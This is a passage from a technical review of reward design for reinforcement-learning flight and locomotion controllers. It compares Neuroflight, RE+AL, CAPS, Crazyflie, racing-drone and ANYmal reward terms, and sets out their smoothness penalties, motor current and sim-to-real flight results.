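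In *Neuroflight*, Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros (2019) replaced the PID controller in Betaflight, the firmware that many drone racers use, with a neural network small enough to run on the drone's own microcontroller. This was new at the time. Others have since done the same with more common autopilots. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) describes flights with a 1.2-kilogram quadcopter, and *Cybflight* (2026) takes it as proven that networks can command the motors directly.

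### What the simulator left out

The Neuroflight simulator holds the drone by its centre of mass, a metre above the ground, so it can rotate but not travel. An earlier version rewarded only accurate rotation. Koch and colleagues compare the resulting controllers to an over-tuned PID controller, which constantly corrects itself and so oscillates.

Holding the drone in place caused another problem. Four equal motor levels produce no rotation, whether the motors run at 5% or 95% of full power, so nothing in the simulation favours the lower setting. On a real drone the extra power makes the aircraft climb. It also uses up the pilot's throttle, because the firmware adds throttle on top of the network's output:

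throttle added = (pilot's throttle) × (1 − highest motor level)

If the network holds one motor at 0.9, full throttle adds only 0.1 to each motor.

Koch and colleagues therefore added two bonuses to the tracking reward. One was 300·(1 − average motor level). The other was

0.5 · Σ max(0, 100² − (change in motor level)²)

summed over the four motors and paid only while the rotation error was below a threshold. The constant 100² suggests that they measured changes as percentages of full power. In simulation, the new training set-up cut the changes in motor level by 88%, and the low-output bonus cut the levels themselves by 91%.

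They also tried penalising the number of oscillations or sudden changes of acceleration, but these penalties could produce a slow square wave, in which the motors switched less often but still jumped between extremes. This is a predictable result of penalising how often a command changes but not how far it changes.

They trained three networks from different random starting points and flew the one with the highest total reward. It performed rolls, flips and a half-loop dive. Its average error was 15 degrees per second in flight, with gusts above 30 miles per hour, and 2.8 when they replayed the same commands in the simulator. The simulated aircraft was an adapted model of the Iris, a camera drone about three times as heavy as NF1, so a large gap between simulation and flight is unsurprising.

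### Five terms and a penalty of a billion

Koch (2019) built a much better model of NF1 for his doctoral thesis, *Flight Controller Synthesis via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. He measured thrust, torque and propeller speed on a test stand, and the simulated motors then matched the real ones' speed to within 5%. He also rewrote the reward. His thesis leaves two of the reward's weights as symbols, but *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) gives all the constants. Each motor level runs from 0 to 1.

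| Term | Amount added to the reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Change in motor level | −100 × the largest change in any motor |
| Low effort | 1000 × (1 − average level), only while the error is inside a set band |
| Progress | previous rotation error − current rotation error |
| Exceeding the limit | −10⁹ × total amount by which motor levels exceed 1 |
| Stopped motor | −10⁹ for each motor at exactly 0 while the pilot commands a rotation |

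The network's raw output can exceed 1, although the software caps it before it reaches the motors. Koch found that without a penalty on this excess, the simulated drone spun faster and faster and did not slow down again. He set the two largest penalties high enough that the policy would not repeat events that should never happen, and notes that the exact figure is flexible.

The reward terms differ greatly in scale. Exceeding the limit by 0.01 on one motor incurs a penalty of 10⁷ points, while the low-effort bonus is at most 1,000 per step. With Koch's discount factor of 0.99, even earning the maximum bonus at every step forever would total only 1,000/(1 − 0.99) = 100,000 points, a hundredth of the penalty. During training, the average reward fell sharply when the policy tried to reduce its error by accelerating harder and ran into the limit. Smoothness changed the reward by only a few points,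 a difference that a critic fitted to returns in the tens of millions probably cannot resolve.

Even without the giant penalties, the reward favoured smoothness only weakly. Suppose all four motors alternate between 0.19 and 0.49 at every step. The penalty for these changes is 30 points. The average level is 0.34, so the low-effort bonus is 660 points as long as the error stays inside the band. A policy that keeps the motors steady but has an error just outside the band gets neither the penalty nor the bonus. If shaking the motors is what keeps the drone inside the band, the shaking policy therefore earns much more reward. Koch defines the band as a percentage of the commanded rate, so it is very narrow for gentle commands.

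The progress term encourages accuracy less than it appears to. It is the change in a potential equal to the negative of the rotation error, and the previous section showed that such terms cancel over a run. Here they don't cancel completely because the term leaves out the discount factor. This leaves a penalty of about 0.01 times the error at each step, or 0.1 points for a steady error of 10 degrees per second. (Koch's own version uses squared errors, which would make it 1 point.) Most of the lasting incentive to track the pilot's commands accurately must come from the bonus inside the band.

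### Smooth handling, hot motors

In simulation, on 100 commands not used in training, the new policy changed its motor levels by an average of 0.02 per step, compared with 0.04 for a PID controller. Koch notes that this was the first time in his work that a network had oscillated less than PID.

He then had the policy flown seven times. The pilot reported precise, smooth handling, and the on-board video showed no shaking. The average error was 5 degrees per second, against 3 when Koch replayed the commands in simulation. But the motors became so hot that the team let them cool between flights. The flight logs showed aggressive oscillation in the motor commands that the pilot could not feel and that was not visible in the video. Koch reports the average change per step as 0.01 in flight and 0.08 in simulation, but he describes it as higher in flight, so the two figures are probably swapped.

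Results differ on how smooth the policy was in simulation. In the simulated comparison from the opening section, Mysore and colleagues found the best Neuroflight policy far rougher than PID. Koch's test used single commands held for two seconds, and his PID controller overshot badly on some of them. That made it easier to beat, which may explain part of the difference.

The project's success rate is also less clear than later accounts suggest. *How to Train your Quadrotor* reports one controllable policy out of dozens, while the CAPS paper mentions a handful. Koch himself writes that he tried dozens of other policies, all of which oscillated so visibly that the team abandoned the flights. He does not say that these policies used the final reward, and he contrasts them with it. The one-in-dozens figure therefore describes a long search through rewards and training set-ups, and may understate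 how often the final reward would have worked.

### RE+AL: three terms, multiplied

Mysore and colleagues blamed the reward, which they found so closely fitted to one network and one simulator that small changes to either made training break down. They also objected to adding the reward's terms together, because a high score on one objective can then make up for a low score on another, so training may produce a policy that ignores an objective.

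Their replacement, RE+AL (short for "REinforcement-based transferable Agents through Learning"), has three terms, each between 0 and 1:

- tracking: 1 − (rotation error)/300, or 0 if the error exceeds 300 degrees per second
- thrust: 1 − |y − 0.34| for each motor level y
- smoothness: 1 − |y_t − y_{t−1}| for each motor

A geometric mean over the four motors gives one thrust score and one smoothness score. A second geometric mean gives the reward:

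reward = (tracking × thrust × smoothness)^(1/3)

The rotation error is the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the errors on the three axes, which is close to the largest of the three.

Two numbers in these formulas come from experience with the machine. The thrust target, μ = 0.34, is the average motor level that NF1 needed to hover under a tuned PID controller, so the designers needed a working controller before they could write the reward for its replacement. The error scale, β = 300 degrees per second, is a bound they found worked well in training.

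The table compares the geometric mean with the ordinary average for two terms.

| Terms | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The arithmetic mean is the same in every row, so a policy gains nothing by improving its weak objective at the expense of its strong one. The geometric mean rises with each row. A small improvement in any term raises it in inverse proportion to that term's current value, so the policy has the most incentive to improve whatever it does worst.

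A term of zero would make the whole product zero and hide any progress on the others. To prevent this, Mysore and colleagues add 0.001 to each term before multiplying, capping the result at 1. A drone whose spin rate is more than 300 degrees per second off target can still get a reward of up to about 0.1.

In the first version of the paper, Mysore and colleagues propose adding rewards together only if their objectives do not conflict and all the terms have the same sign. Few control tasks meet the first condition, since tracking needs motor effort and rewarding smoothness discourages it. The second condition matters mainly when a run can end early, because negative rewards then favour policies that end it quickly. In a run of fixed length, adding a constant to every step's reward can change its sign without changing which policy is best.

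Multiplication does not remove the need for weights, either. When all three terms are close to 1, the reward is approximately

1 − (1/3) × (error/300 + average distance of the motor levels from 0.34 + average change in motor level)

This is an ordinary weighted sum, and β sets the trade-off between accuracy and smoothness. It penalizes changing every motor by 0.3 at each step as much as missing the commanded rate by 90 degrees per second. Under Neuroflight's reward, the penalty for the same shaking was less than 5% of the bonus for staying inside the error band. RE+AL thus gave smoothness far more weight, apart from any difference in how it combined the terms.

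Trained policies also end up where the approximation holds. Their simulated error was typically below 10 degrees per second, which puts the tracking term above 0.95. If multiplying has an advantage over adding well-scaled terms, it is probably early in training, when some terms are still low.

### What else RE+AL changed

The reward was one of several changes. Neuroflight's policy observed the rotation error and its latest change. RE+AL's policy also observed the drone's rotation rate, the latest change in that rate and the last action. Mysore and colleagues had found that the right response to an error depends on how fast the drone is already turning. They included the last action because of the smoothness term.

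RE+AL also changed the pilot commands used in training. In Neuroflight, the command started each run at zero, jumped to a random rotation rate for two seconds and returned to zero. Real pilots rarely hold a rate like that. RE+AL instead used Perlin noise, a method from computer graphics for generating random but smoothly varying signals, and multiplied two such signals to mix gentle and aggressive manoeuvres. A run ended early if the error grew too large. Because RE+AL's rewards are all positive, the policy then lost every reward it would have received in the rest of the run.

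Finally, Mysore and colleagues stopped training much sooner, at about 1 million steps, just after the simulated error fell below 10 degrees per second. Koch had trained for 10 million steps and picked the saved policy with the steadiest simulated responses, from step 2.5 million. Policies trained longer did better in the simulator but often worse on the drone, with noisier motor commands. Mysore and colleagues suspect overfitting to the simulator, though they call the flight evidence preliminary.

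Training took 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours, and every RE+AL policy was fit to fly. The strongest oscillation in the motor commands fell from about 330 hertz to about 130 hertz, and its amplitude was much smaller. The RE+AL networks issued about 730 commands a second, so their commands could not oscillate faster than 365 hertz. If the Neuroflight policy ran at the same rate, it was reversing its commands at almost every step.

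### CAPS on the same drone

CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness) penalises the policy directly during training, rather than through the reward, for giving different actions in consecutive states or in nearly identical ones. Mysore and colleagues kept Neuroflight's algorithm, network design and procedure for loading the policy onto the drone.

Mysore and colleagues first trained policies in simulation with a reward for tracking alone, with and without CAPS. The policies with CAPS tracked about as well and never used more than 20% of motor power, while those without it made much larger and faster changes in motor output. This is the cleanest comparison in the series because both sets of policies had the same reward. The researchers did not repeat it in flight because they did not consider the policies without CAPS safe to fly.

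Even with CAPS, designing the reward required some knowledge of the aircraft. The simulation did not reproduce the effort of staying airborne, and stable flight required a baseline of roughly 30% thrust, so the researchers added a minimum-thrust reward before flying the drone. All ten policies they trained this way could fly, each after at most a million training steps.

They also flew policies trained with only one of the two CAPS penalty terms. Penalising only differences between consecutive actions gave an error of 7.82 degrees per second and a current of 7.59 amps. Penalising only differences between actions in nearly identical states gave 14.85 degrees per second and 4.59 amps. The full method falls between the two on both error and current, but flies more smoothly than either.

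### The flights compared

The table gives average results from the real drone, with the spread where the researchers report one. The smoothness score is the one defined in the opening section, multiplied by 1,000.

| Controller | Error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| RE+AL | 4.20 ± 1.14 | 5.86 ± 3.10 | not reported |
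| CAPS | 9.28 ± 2.31 | 4.86 ± 2.32 | 0.16 ± 0.02 |

NF1's 1.5 amp-hour battery would last about 4 minutes at Neuroflight's current, 11 at PID's, 15 at RE+AL's and 19 at that of CAPS.

RE+AL drew within an amp of the current CAPS drew, a difference well inside the spread of either, and had less than half the tracking error. Direct smoothing therefore had no clear advantage in current over a well-designed reward, and it tracked less accurately. Mysore and colleagues consider an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight, but a racing pilot might not. CAPS has the advantage of a simpler reward, and its error was almost the same in simulation (9.26) as in the air. Both papers report identical figures for PID and Neuroflight, which makes the comparison between RE+AL and CAPS easier to trust, although neither paper's flight table includes the other method.

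RE+AL drew 74% less current than Neuroflight, and CAPS drew 79% less. These savings are too large to doubt, but the exact percentages are less certain. A human pilot flew every test, so no two flights were the same, and the team cut the Neuroflight tests short to protect the motors. Mysore and colleagues describe the Neuroflight current as coming from a hover test similar to RE+AL's flights. The table also includes only one Neuroflight policy, the best its makers had found, so its results come without a measure of spread.

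Mysore and colleagues present RE+AL as the first learned controller trained in simulation to beat a well-tuned PID controller on a real task that PID can solve. The evidence for this is thinner. By axis, the errors were:

| Axis | PID | RE+AL |
|---|---|---|
| Roll | 6.68 | 6.01 ± 1.80 |
| Pitch | 4.54 | 4.52 ± 1.18 |
| Yaw | 3.80 | 2.64 ± 0.18 |

Only the yaw difference is large compared with the spread. The three RE+AL figures average 4.39, slightly worse than the printed overall error of 4.20. The RE+AL policies were also known to favour yaw accuracy at the expense of roll and pitch. A large yaw command sometimes jolted the drone on the other two axes, though the pilot recovered easily. Multiplying the reward terms could not prevent this fault, because all three axes share one tracking term.

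The PID controller might also have performed better with more tuning. Mysore and colleagues set its gains with the 1942 Ziegler–Nichols method. When Koch and colleagues used the same method in simulation, they had to adjust the gains by hand afterwards to reduce overshoot.

### Was it the multiplication?

Between Neuroflight and RE+AL, the researchers changed the reward terms, their relative weights, how they were combined, the observation, the training commands and when training stopped. They did not fly a version with only one of these changes. Training for less time might have been enough to make the Neuroflight policy smoother, and so might letting it observe its last action. The results show that a reward-based design can produce smooth flight on this drone, but not which part of the design was responsible.

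Mysore and colleagues argue indirectly that the gap between simulation and reality was too small to explain Neuroflight's failures. They fed the recorded motor commands from 160 half-second pieces of flight data into the simulated drone. After 3 milliseconds, its rotation rate differed from the real drone's by about 3 degrees per second, and the difference kept growing. They reason that a controller acting every 1.4 milliseconds needs the simulation to be accurate only over about two steps. This standard seems too lenient, because training maximises a return that, with a discount factor of 0.99, depends on roughly the next hundred steps, and small errors in the motor model can accumulate over them.

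Better evidence on multiplying rewards comes from four simulated benchmarks: the running HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, the pendulum, and Acrobot, a pendulum with two links. Mysore and colleagues trained policies on each task with summed and with multiplied rewards, using PPO, SAC and DDPG (TD3's predecessor). The table shows average scores on the summed reward, first for policies trained on the sum and then for those trained on the product.

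| Task | DDPG | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2273 → 1659 | 1875 → 1435 | 949 → 1260 |
| Ant | 1687 → 1543 | 362 → 198 | 1300 → −138 |
| Acrobot | 463 → 649 | 462 → 514 | 513 → 736 |
| Pendulum | 298 → 349 | 287 → 312 | 416 → 405 |

Policies trained on the product scored higher than those trained on the sum in six of the twelve cases, even though the score was the sum. On HalfCheetah, they scored lower under DDPG and PPO. Mysore and colleagues found that the policies trained on the sum ran further there by using more power and pushing more joints to their limits, a trade that the sum permits. Whether the product did worse on HalfCheetah therefore depends on how much the designer cares about distance. When the score was the product instead, the policies trained on the product scored higher in nine of the twelve cases.

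They put more emphasis on consistency. Across both scoring methods, results varied less between training runs with the product in 19 of 24 comparisons. Low variation is useful to someone who has to fly the trained controller, but it can also mean that training fails the same way each time. On Ant, SAC trained on the product got stuck in the same poor behaviour in every run.

Acrobot is the most informative of the four tasks because it is the only one where both versions used the same terms, scaled to the same range and without tuned weights. The product did better with all three algorithms, so multiplication helped there beyond the effect of scaling. On the other tasks, as on the drone, scaling and multiplication were introduced together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The evidence also points to scaling as a cause of the Ant failure, because SAC failed there even when the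 reward was the rescaled progress term alone. Mysore and colleagues expect that adjusting the individual terms would fix this, but the designer would then be tuning by hand again.

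## Reward terms for other drones and aircraft

The researchers changed several parts of the design between NF1 controllers. Two sets of experiments on smaller drones come closer to isolating the effects of single reward terms, because the researchers varied one weight or replaced one penalty with another and kept the rest of the training the same.

### Early quadrotors

Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017), in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to fly a Hummingbird, a 665-gram quadrotor (a drone with four propellers), to a target point. At each step the network lost

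0.004·‖p‖ + 0.0002·‖a‖ + 0.0003·‖ω‖ + 0.0005·‖v‖

where p is the position error, a the action, ω the rotation rate and v the velocity. They set the last three weights roughly, so that each term would be about a tenth of the size of the first. Nothing in this reward penalises a change in the action.

A simple classical controller with low gains added its output to the network's, because the simulation sometimes broke down numerically when the drone spun very fast early in training. That controller could not fly the drone on its own. Together, the two flew the real Hummingbird around a one-metre square and recovered it when someone threw it upside down at about 5 metres per second. The drone was steadier in reality than in simulation, probably because the simulation left out air drag and gyroscopic effects. Hwangbo and colleagues report only one set of weights, so it is unclear how much the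 three small terms contributed.

In *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*, Molchanov, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the reward's weight on rotation rate while keeping the weights on position error at 1 and action size at 0.05. Their network directly controlled the motors of a Crazyflie, a drone that weighed 33 grams as flown. They tested each policy on the real drone and in RotorS, a more detailed simulator than the one used for training.

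| Weight on rotation rate | Position error in RotorS (m) | Position error in flight (m) | Tilt error in flight (degrees) | Oscillation in flight (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | training failed | – | – | – |
| 0.05 | no takeoff | 0.14 | 3.52 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 2.07 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 2.59 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 2.34 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | training failed | – | – | – |

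The policy that failed to take off in RotorS flew the real drone. RotorS was also a poor predictor of the best weight. A weight of 0.25 did best there, with a much smaller tilt error than 0.10, but it more than doubled the position error in flight. Molchanov and colleagues also tried a reward with a velocity term, using the same ratios between weights as Hwangbo and colleagues. This reward was harder to tune and performed slightly worse, with a position error of 0.14 metres in flight.

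They report no significant oscillation in any of these policies, even though none had an action-rate penalty. But their measure could have missed oscillation above 50 hertz, because it is the highest frequency with a clear spike in the drone's roll and pitch, which were recorded only 100 times a second. On NF1, the motors oscillated at about 330 hertz while the airframe flew smoothly.

Molchanov and colleagues made other choices that also favoured smooth flight. They simulated the motors' lag and noise so that the policy could not exploit unrealistically fast motors. For each reward, they trained five policies, kept the two with the smallest position errors and flew the one that looked smoother in simulation. They also removed a software filter from the gyroscope, and the shorter delay significantly reduced the real drone's oscillation.

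### Seven ways to smooth a Crazyflie

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy*, compared five smoothness terms on a newer Crazyflie. Their policy outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates 100 times a second, and a low-level controller turns these into motor commands. The reward is

(task reward) + λ·exp(−A)

where A is the quantity to keep small. Both parts lie between 0 and 1 before weighting. They tuned the settings for each choice of A separately, which makes the comparison fairer than one at equal weights.

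They also tried clipping actions that exceed a threshold and applying a low-pass filter to the commands, neither of which changes the reward. The real drone then flew figure-eights with top speeds of 0.6, 1.6 and 2.5 metres per second. The table gives its average distance from the target in metres. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, and snap is the rate of change of jerk.

| Method | Slow | Normal | Fast |
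|---|---|---|---|
| Change in action | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| Size of action | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.110 |
| Acceleration | 0.183 | 0.329 | failed |
| Jerk | 0.024 | 0.047 | failed |
| Snap | 0.026 | failed | failed |
| Clipping | 0.035 | 0.077 | 0.310 |
| Low-pass filter | failed | failed | failed |

The policy trained with a penalty on changes in the action tracked best at every speed, and its lead at high speed was far larger than the spread between repeated flights. But those repeated flights used a single policy, which Chen and colleagues picked at random from three they had trained, so the spread does not show how much the results would vary if they trained again.

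Chen and colleagues point out that limiting changes in the action also limits snap indirectly, because the action sets the rotation rates and the thrust. But penalising snap itself worked only at the slowest speed, possibly because snap depends on the low-level controller and the motors' lag as well as on the action the policy chooses. This may make it harder for the critic to learn which command caused a snap penalty.

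The table doesn't include a policy without smoothing, and the closest comparison is a test of different smoothness weights. At λ = 0.2, some of the fast flights failed, and larger weights made the drone less agile and less accurate. Chen and colleagues chose 0.4, which limits smoothness to 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of the reward. They measured tracking accuracy but not motor oscillation or current, so the weight that gave the most accurate tracking may not be the one that strains the motors least.

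Their policy did slightly better in simulation when it did not observe its previous action, even though the penalty depends on that action. They suspect that observing it makes learning less stable, because the policy that produces the action keeps changing. At 100 steps a second the drone's state changes little between steps, so the policy can probably infer roughly what it last commanded.

A later ablation supports penalties on motion. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises higher-order derivatives of the drone's position and attitude, and reports that this makes flight much smoother. The reasoning is that low-level controllers cannot follow erratic commands accurately, so a policy with little jerk should transfer better to other drones. The ablation is consistent with the Crazyflie results, where the jerk penalty worked well at the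 two lower speeds. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), which trains a quadrotor to fly through narrow gaps, penalises the size of the action, changes in the action, and speeds above 4 metres per second.

### Racing

A racing drone needs abrupt commands to win, so a smoothness penalty could hurt its performance more than another drone's. Swift, which won 15 of 25 races against three human champions in 2022, was still trained with two penalties on its commands. One grew with the commanded rotation rates and the other with the squared change in the command. The rest of the reward added points for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view, and subtracted 5 points for a crash.

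*SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a racing policy that works from camera images and commands the motors directly. Its reward has no penalty on changes in the motor commands. At each step it is

5·(progress in metres) − (rate penalty) + 30·(gate bonus)

The gate bonus is largest at the centre of the gate and falls to zero at the edge. The rate penalty is

(exp(min(Ω, 17)) − 1) / (2·90·10⁵)

where Ω is the sum of the rotation rates on the three axes, in radians per second and ignoring sign, and 90 is the number of steps per second. At Ω = 10 the penalty is only 0.001, at 14 it is 0.07, at 16 it is 0.49, and from 17 upwards it stays at 1.34. Flying straight towards a gate at 20 metres per second earns 5 × 20/90 = 1.11 per step. The policy can therefore turn almost freely up to a point, beyond which turning faster soon costs more than it gains.

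This penalty protects the sensors more than the motors, since fast rotation blurs the camera image and can exceed the gyroscope's range. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a sensor passing its limit on the 966-gram drone that won an autonomous race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and also beat three champion human pilots. The drone's network could take a motor from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds. Its hard manoeuvres, together with vibration, pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and the drone then lost track of its position.

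The winning controller crashed in two of seven flights for this reason. Both crashes were among the four flights that used raw accelerometer readings. In the other three, software replaced the faulty readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and all three succeeded. Seven flights is a small sample, but the results suggest that a designer can sometimes correct the sensor's error instead of making the controller gentler. The team had tried several reward functions that traded speed against robustness, and it raced the network with the fastest lap.

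SkyDreamer also has no penalty for hitting a gate, because its designers found that one hindered learning and had no advantage over ending the run. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) goes further and rewards two simulated drones for winning the race, with no separate reward for flying fast. The policies learned agile flight and racing tactics, and flew on real drones without further training. This is good evidence that designers can drop rewards for speed, but it doesn't show whether they can also drop command penalties.

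### Setting the speed of the response

A designer may want a drone that inspects bridges or factories to fly more slowly and stop without overshooting. Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) tried to set this behaviour through the reward in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*. They trained baseline, acrobatic and inspection policies for a simulated Crazyflie. All three were meant to be critically damped, meaning that they reach the target as fast as possible without overshooting.

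The baseline reward at each step is

0.05 + 0.25·(0.6·exp(−0.5d²) + 0.4·exp(−20d²)) + 0.25·exp(−4h²) + 0.1·exp(−v²) + 0.15·exp(−0.5θ²) − 0.1·‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

where d is the horizontal distance to the target, h the height error, v the speed and θ the angle between the drone's orientation and the desired one. The constant 0.05 rewards the drone for staying in the air.

The distance term combines a wide exponential with a narrow one. The wide curve is steepest 1 metre from the target and draws the drone in from far away. The narrow curve is steepest at 16 centimetres and rewards precision near the target. The acrobatic reward changes the 0.5 in the wide curve to 4. The inspection reward does the same and also changes the 20 in the narrow curve to 150. The table gives the value of the bracket around the two exponentials:

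| Distance from target | Baseline | Acrobatic | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 m | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 cm | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 cm | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 2 cm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A drone that stays a metre from its target still receives over a third of the distance reward under the baseline, but almost none under the acrobatic reward, which therefore gives a stronger incentive to arrive sooner. The inspection reward gives the same incentive at long range, so the inspection policy's slower response must come from other terms, such as the reward for low speed. Flying at half a metre per second loses 0.009 points per step under the acrobatic reward, 0.022 under the baseline and 0.047 under the inspection reward.

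The other main control is early termination. Training ends a run if the drone sinks below 10 centimetres, strays 3 metres from the target, or exceeds a limit on speed or rotation rate. The speed limit is 1.0 for the acrobatic policy, 0.8 for the baseline and 0.2 for inspection. The inspection policy also has a much lower limit on rotation rate and may not roll or pitch beyond 15 degrees. A baseline drone hovering perfectly earns 0.8 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it would lose 80 points of future reward if its run ended, far more than any speed penalty in the formula.

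The inspection policy's action-rate penalty has a weight of 0.02, a fifth of the baseline's, even though this policy is meant to be the gentlest. Lagos Suarez and colleagues reduced the weight because a heavy penalty combined with the tight rotation limits leaves the drone short of its target.

In 100 simulated trials per policy, the acrobatic policy settled fastest and the inspection policy slowest. At least three quarters of the trials had no overshoot in position, and the final errors stayed within the intended 2%. Overshoot in yaw was larger. If the speed limits are in metres per second, the inspection policy probably flew faster in testing than its training limit of 0.2 allowed. Below that speed, a drone could cover at most 2 metres in a 10-second trial, but more than a quarter of random starts would be farther away than that.

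The acrobatic and baseline designs differ only in the wide distance curve, the speed reward and the speed limit, so the faster response fairly clearly comes from those changes. The inspection design changes nearly everything, so the causes of its behavior are harder to identify. Lagos Suarez and colleagues did not test any policy without the action-rate penalty, and they leave flights on a real drone to future work.

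Yu and Lee (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV*, take another approach to lasting errors by penalising the accumulated position error as well as the current one, much as a PID controller responds to both. The penalty for a small offset therefore grows the longer it lasts. They also train two cooperating policies with separate rewards, one for position and one for yaw, so that aggressive yaw control is less likely to disturb the rest of the flight. RE+AL, which used a single tracking term for all three axes, had this problem. In simulation, the split design learned faster and flew more stably than a single policy.

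### Constants taken from the aircraft

Nearly all these designs discourage fast rotation. Hwangbo, Molchanov, Yu and Lee, and SkyDreamer penalised the actual rotation rate, Swift penalised the commanded rate, and the Luleå team ended runs that exceeded a rate limit. *E2E-Fly* (2026), a guide to training quadrotors for several tasks, recommends a penalty on rotation rate to suppress high-frequency oscillation. Penalties on changes in the command are also common, but fewer designs use them.

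The designers mostly chose the reward weights by judgement or trial. Measurements of the aircraft entered elsewhere, mainly in the simulator:

| Design | Constants specific to the aircraft | Numbers the designers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues | mass, size, thrust needed to hover | four reward weights |
| Molchanov and colleagues | estimated Crazyflie dynamics, including thrust-to-weight ratio | weights on rotation rate and action |
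| Chen and colleagues | mass, inertia, thrust coefficient, motor response time | smoothness weight of 0.4 |
| Lagos Suarez and colleagues | mass, thrust coefficient | weights, curve widths, termination limits |
| *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* | a box of 34 × 34 × 11 cm around the drone | speed limit of 4 m/s |

Swift's simulator needed the most data. Its developers fitted the aerodynamic forces to recorded flights, identified the low-level controller's gains from its logs and modelled the falling battery voltage. They then corrected the simulation with about 50 seconds of more flight data and retrained the policy.

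Chen and colleagues measured how much such constants matter by making each one 30% too high in the simulator. The correctly calibrated policy had an error of 0.028 metres at normal speed. The wrong motor response time raised it to 0.036, the wrong inertia to 0.041 and the wrong thrust coefficient to 0.107. With the wrong mass, the drone could not complete the flight. Varying the thrust coefficient at random during training reduced the error to 0.035, but the same method did not fix the failure caused by the wrong mass.

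Mass and thrust also determine what an action-size penalty does. In the design by Molchanov and colleagues, an action of −1 turns a motor off, 0 gives half thrust and 1 gives full thrust. The Crazyflie can lift 1.9 times its own weight, so it hovers at 53% of full thrust. That is an action of 0.05, where the penalty is almost zero. A drone that can lift four times its weight would need an action of −0.5 to hover, and the same penalty would push it to climb.

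Hwangbo and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the hovering thrust to the network's output. Lagos Suarez and colleagues avoided it by making an output of zero correspond to the hovering motor speed, which works out to about 16,000 revolutions per minute. RE+AL's designers also had to know how much thrust keeps their aircraft hovering, but they wrote it into the reward as a thrust target of 0.34.

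A weight can also reflect only the units of measurement rather than a term's importance. *Wing Kinematics-Based Flight Control Strategy in Insect-Inspired Flight Systems* trains a simulated bumblebee to recover its hover after a disturbance, with penalties on position, attitude, linear and angular velocity, the action and its rate of change. The velocity terms have weights 10,000 times larger than the others to compensate for the simulation's units, which make the terms differ in size by up to four orders of magnitude.

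## Reward terms for legged robots, humanoids and robot arms

A drone can hover with almost constant motor levels, but a legged robot has to keep moving its joints to walk. A penalty on effort or movement therefore lowers the reward for good walking as well as bad. The designer has to discourage rough movement without making the reward for standing still higher than the reward for walking.

### Nine terms for a walking robot

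In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints, to walk over slopes, stairs and obstacles. They simulated 4,096 copies of the robot at once and finished training in under 20 minutes. Fifty times a second, the policy sets a target angle for each joint, and a low-level controller turns the targets into torques.

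The table lists every term of the reward, grouped by purpose. Amounts are in points per second, and φ(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/0.25), which is 1 when there is no error and 0.37 when the error is 0.5.

| Purpose | Amount added | Fault it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 × φ(error in horizontal velocity) | ignoring the commanded speed or direction |
| Task | 0.5 × φ(error in turning rate) | ignoring the commanded turn |
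| Task | −4 × (vertical velocity)² | bouncing |
| Task | −0.05 × ‖roll and pitch rates‖² | rocking |
| Smoothness | −0.001 × (‖joint accelerations‖² + ‖joint speeds‖²) | jerky or needlessly fast joints |
| Smoothness | −0.25 × ‖rate of change of joint targets‖² | abrupt commands |
| Hardware protection | −0.00002 × ‖joint torques‖² | straining the motors |
| Hardware protection | −0.001 × (number of collisions) | hitting things with a knee, shank or the side of a foot |
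| Style | 2 × sum over feet of (time in the air − 0.5 s) | short, shuffling steps |

Rudin and colleagues added the last term partly because longer steps look better. If the robot's body touches the ground, the run ends.

A designer should check these weights before copying them. In a walking leg, one joint and its target could plausibly both swing 0.3 radians either side of centre twice a second. At the printed weights, the penalties for that joint alone would be about 1.1 points per second for acceleration and 1.8 for changes in its target, while perfect tracking adds only 1.5. ANYmal did learn to walk, so training probably used different units or weights. The printed collision penalty is too small to matter, at 0.001 points per second for a knee resting on the ground.

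The nine terms do not prescribe a gait, but the policy always settled on a trot. The gait often had faults, such as a dragging leg or a body held much too high or too low. Rudin and colleagues removed these by retuning the weights, so the published weights came from trial and error guided by watching the robot. The paper does not test the effect of removing a term.

The same reward worked for an older ANYmal and for one carrying an arm that added 20% to its weight. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, the team reduced the torque penalty. This is a little surprising, since a lighter robot with shorter legs needs less torque, which would already have shrunk the squared penalty. Cassie, a two-legged robot, walked only after the team added a tenth term that rewarded standing on one foot.

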